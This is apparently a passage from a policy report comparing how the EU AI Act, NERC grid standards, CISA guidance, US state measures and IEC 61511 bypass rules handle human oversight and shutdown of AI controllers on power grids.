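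For systems too fast for anyone to override, the words "appropriate and proportionate" allow for limits that engineers set in advance. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, the Act's oversight measures include built-in constraints that the system can't override.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system's operation. The Act specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, so a grid controller's log might omit the filtered inputs or random numbers that investigators would need to rerun a decision.

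Under Article 26, the deployer (the company that uses the system) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Grid investigations can take longer than that. ENTSO-E, for example, published its final report on the April 2025 Iberian blackout in 2026. A company would presumably save its logs after a blackout, but might not save those from a smaller disturbance whose importance becomes clear only later.

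Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks, the oversight measures and how to read the logs. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider could probably supply a neural network without feature attribution or any similar explanation method.

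Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a decision based on high-risk AI significantly affects them, but it excludes systems in the critical-infrastructure category. If an AI system chose which district lost power, a resident there couldn't use the Act to find out what role it had played. Critical-infrastructure systems are also exempt from the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some deployers of high-risk AI must carry out. These exceptions may be meant to protect security, since details of a grid's defences would help an attacker, but they leave the public with less information than Mushkani's proposal would provide.

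Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who had to call a manager before pressing stop would arguably lack that authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

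Under the Act, a company that builds a tool for its own control room is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties. It must test the system before use against metrics chosen in advance. It must also make the system robust, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. The technical file must include an assessment of the oversight measures, but the Act doesn't explicitly require a trial in which operators try to catch the system's mistakes.

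The provider must also report serious incidents. It must report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it. A blackout may not qualify. After Spain's blackout, most of the country had power again by the next morning, so a company could argue that a similar event was serious but reversible. Injury or serious property damage would also require a report, generally under a longer deadline.

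### Who has authority under North American grid standards?

NERC's reliability standards become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. The standards regulate functions such as keeping voltages within limits, whatever equipment performs them.

The NERC standard TOP-001-6 requires each transmission operator, the company that runs part of the transmission network, to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions. Power plants and distribution companies must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, which excludes discussion of possible options. A recommendation from AI or other software therefore becomes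 an operating instruction only when an operator gives the order.

This definition assumes that important commands pass between people. COM-002-4, for example, requires operators who give a spoken instruction to have the receiver repeat it, which catches misheard numbers. An AI controller that sends settings straight to generators bypasses this step. Automatic generation control has done the same for decades, but it follows a formula that operators can check.

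TOP-010-1(i) requires transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm software stops working, as it did in Ohio in 2003. No similar requirement exists for AI tools that condense alarms, and such a tool could omit an important alarm while it keeps running.

The closest thing to a rulebook for automated grid decisions is PRC-012-2, the standard on remedial action schemes. It requires:

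- a review by the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid, before a new or modified scheme enters service
- an evaluation at least every five years, which covers harmful interactions with other automation and what happens if the scheme operates by mistake
- an analysis within 120 days after the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should
- a functional test at least every six years, or every twelve for schemes with limited impact

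Evaluating interactions would have been valuable in South Australia before the 2016 blackout. Testing a learned controller every six years would be far too infrequent if engineers retrained it every few months.

PRC-012-2, NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, might not cover a learned controller. NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one designed to detect "predetermined" system conditions and take corrective action. The short written rules that most schemes use clearly fit this definition. A neural network that responds to any combination of measurements may not, because nobody specified the conditions beforehand. The definition also excludes generator controls such as automatic voltage regulation. NERC could interpret the definition broadly, but as written, a scheme with one readable rule gets a more thorough review than an uninterpretable network that adjusts a dozen generators.

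EOP-011-4 covers emergency plans, including manual load shedding. Operators must be able to disconnect customers fast enough to deal with the emergency, but the standard doesn't set an exact number of minutes because the time available depends on the emergency. The plan must also minimise overlap with circuits that automatic load shedding would use, so that manual action doesn't weaken this faster defence. For example, if relays are set to disconnect 1,000 MW when frequency collapses, and operators have already disconnected 300 MW of that to relieve a shortage, the relays have only 700 MW left to disconnect.

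None of these standards addresses AI, and NERC's current work mostly deals with it indirectly. PJM (2026) lists NERC definitions that mention AI training and deployment, but as activities at data centres that the grid has to supply with power. Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC standards in Texas, listed a project on third-party cloud services whose informal comment period ended on 21 August 2026. The project could affect whether control rooms may use AI models that run on outside servers, but it wouldn't settle who can override them.

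In November 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute launched a forum on AI and the power system. Its co-chair Howard Gugel, a senior NERC official, said he looked forward to the forum's work on AI uses and "appropriate controls" (Riley, *EPRI unveils AI-Power Exchange for high-level stakeholders*). His remarks suggest that the industry is still working out what those controls should be.

### Advice from nine security agencies

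The fullest official advice on overriding AI in operational technology is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents. It creates no legal duties, and all actions taken under it are voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

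The agencies advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. If a tool only makes recommendations, a company can send them through its existing procedure for approving changes. When AI updates control logic directly, the agencies suggest adding points where a person must intervene. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger the intervention. The agencies warn that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice.

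Involving a person in every decision could be dangerous on a grid, as Spain's manually switched reactors showed. The agencies write "limit", which leaves room for automatic action, but they don't explain how a company should decide when waiting for approval is riskier than acting without it.

Their advice on fallback is clearer. They say companies should set thresholds at which control returns to systems without AI, for example when the AI's output no longer meets performance or safety requirements. They also say companies should be able to switch any process that uses AI back to traditional automation or manual operation, and staff should know how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies don't say how to choose the thresholds, so a company would need its own calculation, like the one for the voltage monitor described earlier.

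Companies should also log the AI's inputs and outputs, and record its actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator who sees that a breaker opened under an operator's account might wrongly conclude that the operator opened it. The agencies also want companies to know the ratio of false alarms to real events. This ratio would reveal the problem described earlier, in which nearly all of an operator's objections to a reliable system are mistaken.

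The agencies have mixed views on explanation tools. They encourage operators to ask for documentation of how the AI reached its output, and they encourage companies to explore interpretable models. But they also write that explanation tools are meant to help AI developers, and call it "an open question" whether the tools would be adequate for operational technology. They are more definite that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses.

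Testing should begin on equipment built for the purpose, then move to realistic systems that aren't in service, and only then to live equipment. When buying equipment, a company should negotiate control over when AI features are enabled or disabled, and ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor. This matters because an update may add AI to equipment the company already owns.

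The guidance is least useful for closed-loop control. Its two worked examples cover predicting when equipment needs maintenance. In one, the AI can read data but can't send commands, and in the other, the stated risk is that someone replaces a part too early. The guidance offers sensible principles for a company that wants AI to control voltage, but no example of how to apply them.

### What are US states doing?

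State regulators have started by asking how utilities use AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, dates New York's audit to 17 September 2026 and reports that it covers gas, water and electric utilities. According to Utility Dive (2026), the state's Public Service Commission wants a complete inventory of AI uses and each utility's policies, procedures and protocols. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks.

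Utilities in New York must report on their use of AI every six months and have 60 days to file the first report, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. If the 60 days run from the vote, the first reports are due by 16 November 2026. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further regulation is needed.

The order is binding and requires disclosure, but reports of it describe no requirement that anyone be able to override the AI. A utility with an override procedure would presumably have to disclose it. The order's broad definition of AI includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The uses that regulators and utilities have described so far, such as outage predictions and the analysis of drone images, are very different from closed-loop control. But the commission noted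 that the actual extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear".

Connecticut may follow. In October 2026 its attorney general and a ratepayer advocate urged the state's utility regulator to review the use of AI in electric, gas and water systems (Keller 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that the two want details of each AI system, including its level of human oversight. For override, the level of oversight is more useful to know than a simple inventory, because "AI for voltage control" could describe either a system that advises operators or one that acts on its own. So far this is only a petition, which places no duty on utilities.

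Arizona's inquiry began earlier and has a more optimistic purpose. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) describes a docket opened on 24 March 2026 to explore AI in the daily operation of plants and distribution systems. A trade article, EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove*, advises utilities to log every retraining of a model as they would log a change to a relay's settings.

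Montana came closest to requiring a way to shut AI off. An early version of a Montana bill required a company that used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The company also had to consider what disruption a shutdown might cause, and to review its risk management policy every year and test it.

The Montana Legislature removed the shutdown requirement from *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). The bill's marked-up text shows an amendment, requested by its sponsor, that replaced "shutdown capabilities" in the title with "a risk management policy". The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), which still lists it under a title about requiring shutdowns.

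As enacted, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires a company only to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The company writes the policy after deploying the AI system, which may already be in control by then. The Act sets no deadline, doesn't require the company to test the policy or send it to anyone, and specifies no penalty. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. The requirement now appears in the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), section 2-10-205 of the state's code.

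Even this duty applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define. Disconnecting a town would surely qualify, but moving a tap changer one step might not, even though many such steps together could cause an overload. The Act also excludes technology that gives information or recommendations in natural language, if it is subject to a policy that prohibits unlawful content. A language-model assistant in a control room could therefore be excluded.

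The Act's main purpose is to protect computing from regulation. It permits government restrictions on private computing only where they are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored. If a state agency later required a shutdown capability, a company might use the Act to challenge the requirement.

### How do safety standards treat a bypass?

For decades, engineers in other industries have had detailed rules for switching off automatic protection. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants such as refineries. Both are voluntary, but regulators often treat them as good practice, and contracts may require them. Grid protection generally follows its own standards.

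Under these standards, a safety function has to meet a target for how rarely it fails when needed. Safety integrity level 2, for instance, allows an average probability of failure between 0.001 and 0.01 for functions that are seldom called on. A bypass disables the function, so if it fails with probability $p$ when active and people bypass it for a fraction $b$ of the time, the average is

$$p_{avg} = (1-b)\,p + b$$

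With $p = 0.005$, the function meets level 2. If staff bypass it for 1% of the year, about three and a half days, the average rises to 0.015 and the function no longer meets the target. Staff could bypass it for at most about 44 hours a year and still meet the target, unless something else provided equivalent protection during that time.

IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with a safety device bypassed only if an analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. Designers should minimise the need for bypasses and restrict access to them, for example with key locks or passwords. The plant needs written procedures for authorising, recording and ending each bypass. Like the NRC's instructions after Three Mile Island, these rules make it harder to remove protection than to add it.

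IEC 61511 also requires a manual way to trigger the shutdown, independent of the computer that normally decides. Once the safety system has put the process in a safe state, the process must stay there until someone resets it. The plant's safety specification can make exceptions to either requirement. An AI controller on a grid could have both safeguards if an operator could switch to the fallback without using the AI's software and the AI couldn't take back control by itself. But unlike a chemical plant, a grid can't reach a safe state by shutting down.

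These standards offer little support for learned safety functions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" for levels 2 to 4. Among the newer documents that Sharma and Pursiainen describe, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 discusses using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 covers whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify that the transfer works.

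### What do the rules leave out?

The table compares what each instrument demands. Connecticut's petition is absent because it demands nothing from utilities yet.

| Instrument | Approval | Stopping | Explanation | Fallback | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties binding from December 2027) | Not required for grid AI | Stop button or similar | Deployer must be able to interpret the output; customers have no right to an explanation | Must halt in a safe state | Before use, against metrics set in advance |
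| NERC standards (binding) | Operating instructions come from people; automatic schemes can act alone | No stop function specified for AI | Analysis after a remedial action scheme operates | Emergency plans with manual load shedding | Remedial action schemes every 6 or 12 years |
| CISA and partners' guidance (voluntary) | Advised for most active control | Ability to bypass or disable the AI | Logs advised; explanation tools in doubt | Traditional automation or manual operation | In stages, before live use |
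| New York's order (binding) | None | None | Inventory and policies go to the regulator | None | None |
| Montana's Act (binding) | None | None | None | None | None; only a policy required |
| IEC 61511 (voluntary unless adopted) | Authorisation for each bypass | Independent manual shutdown, with exceptions | Record of bypasses | Other protection during a bypass | Periodic tests of safety functions |

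Suppose a US company lets a learned controller set the voltages of its generators. In New York it would have to report the controller, and in Montana it might have to write a policy. NERC's standards would require its transmission operator to keep the grid reliable, which would be hard without a way to take control back. But none of these rules expressly requires anyone to be able to switch the controller off. A company in the EU would have to provide a stop function after December 2027 if the controller counts as a safety component and wasn't already in service.

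No instrument in the table sets a maximum time for an operator or a fallback to take control from AI. A single limit wouldn't suit every system, but regulators could require each company to calculate the time available and show in tests that its fallback takes control within that time.

The AI Act requires trained overseers who know about automation bias, and NERC requires certified operators, but neither requires a test of how many errors these people catch. A company could satisfy both with staff who approve nearly every wrong recommendation.
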